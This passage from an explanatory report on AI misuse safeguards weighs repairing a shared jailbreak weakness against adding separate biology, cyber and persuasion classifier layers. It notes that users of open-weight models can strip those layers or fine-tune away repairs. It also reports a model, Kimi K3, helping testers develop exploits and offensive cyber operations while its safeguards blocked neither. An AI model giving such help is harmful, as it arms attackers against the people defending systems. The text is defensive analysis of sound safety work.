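| Add a biology layer | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 0.13% |

The figures for persuasion are the same as those for cyber. The repair is better for a company whose main concern is avoiding any serious failure. With these figures, the biology layer prevents more expected damage if a biology failure is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a failure in either of the other domains. It also does more to prevent all three domains from failing together, because a strong, separate layer in one domain is enough to prevent a joint failure.

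If the developer took the repair as a reason to drop the classifiers, perhaps to reduce false refusals, any technique that exploited the remaining weakness would succeed in every domain. The chance of all three failing would then rise to 2.5%, four times what it was before the repair.

Repairing a shared mechanism makes most sense when the developer can retest the model after every update, and when the domains at risk have no good separate barrier. Separate layers are better when one domain is much more dangerous than the rest and depends on knowledge or materials that few people need, which describes biological weapons better than cyberattacks. A developer who is unsure whether the domains share a mechanism also has more reason to choose separate layers, because the benefit of separate layers doesn't depend on it.

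### When users can remove the outer layers

The developer of an open-weight model has fewer options, because users can discard the outer layers and may be able to undo a repair by fine-tuning. As Constantin notes, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped British and American government testers develop exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations, and that its safeguards blocked neither.

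Removing knowledge from a model before release is one of the few measures that still have an effect when someone runs the model on their own computer. With Roland and colleagues' method, a developer could delete the sensitive modules from the public version and keep the full version for trusted users. But anyone with the right data and enough computing power could restore much of the knowledge.

Protection also depends on defenses outside the model. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open models had about the same cyber ability as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was smaller than through most of 2025. Even if a closed model's safeguards work perfectly, defenders may have only those few months to patch their systems before attackers can get similar help from an open model without such safeguards.
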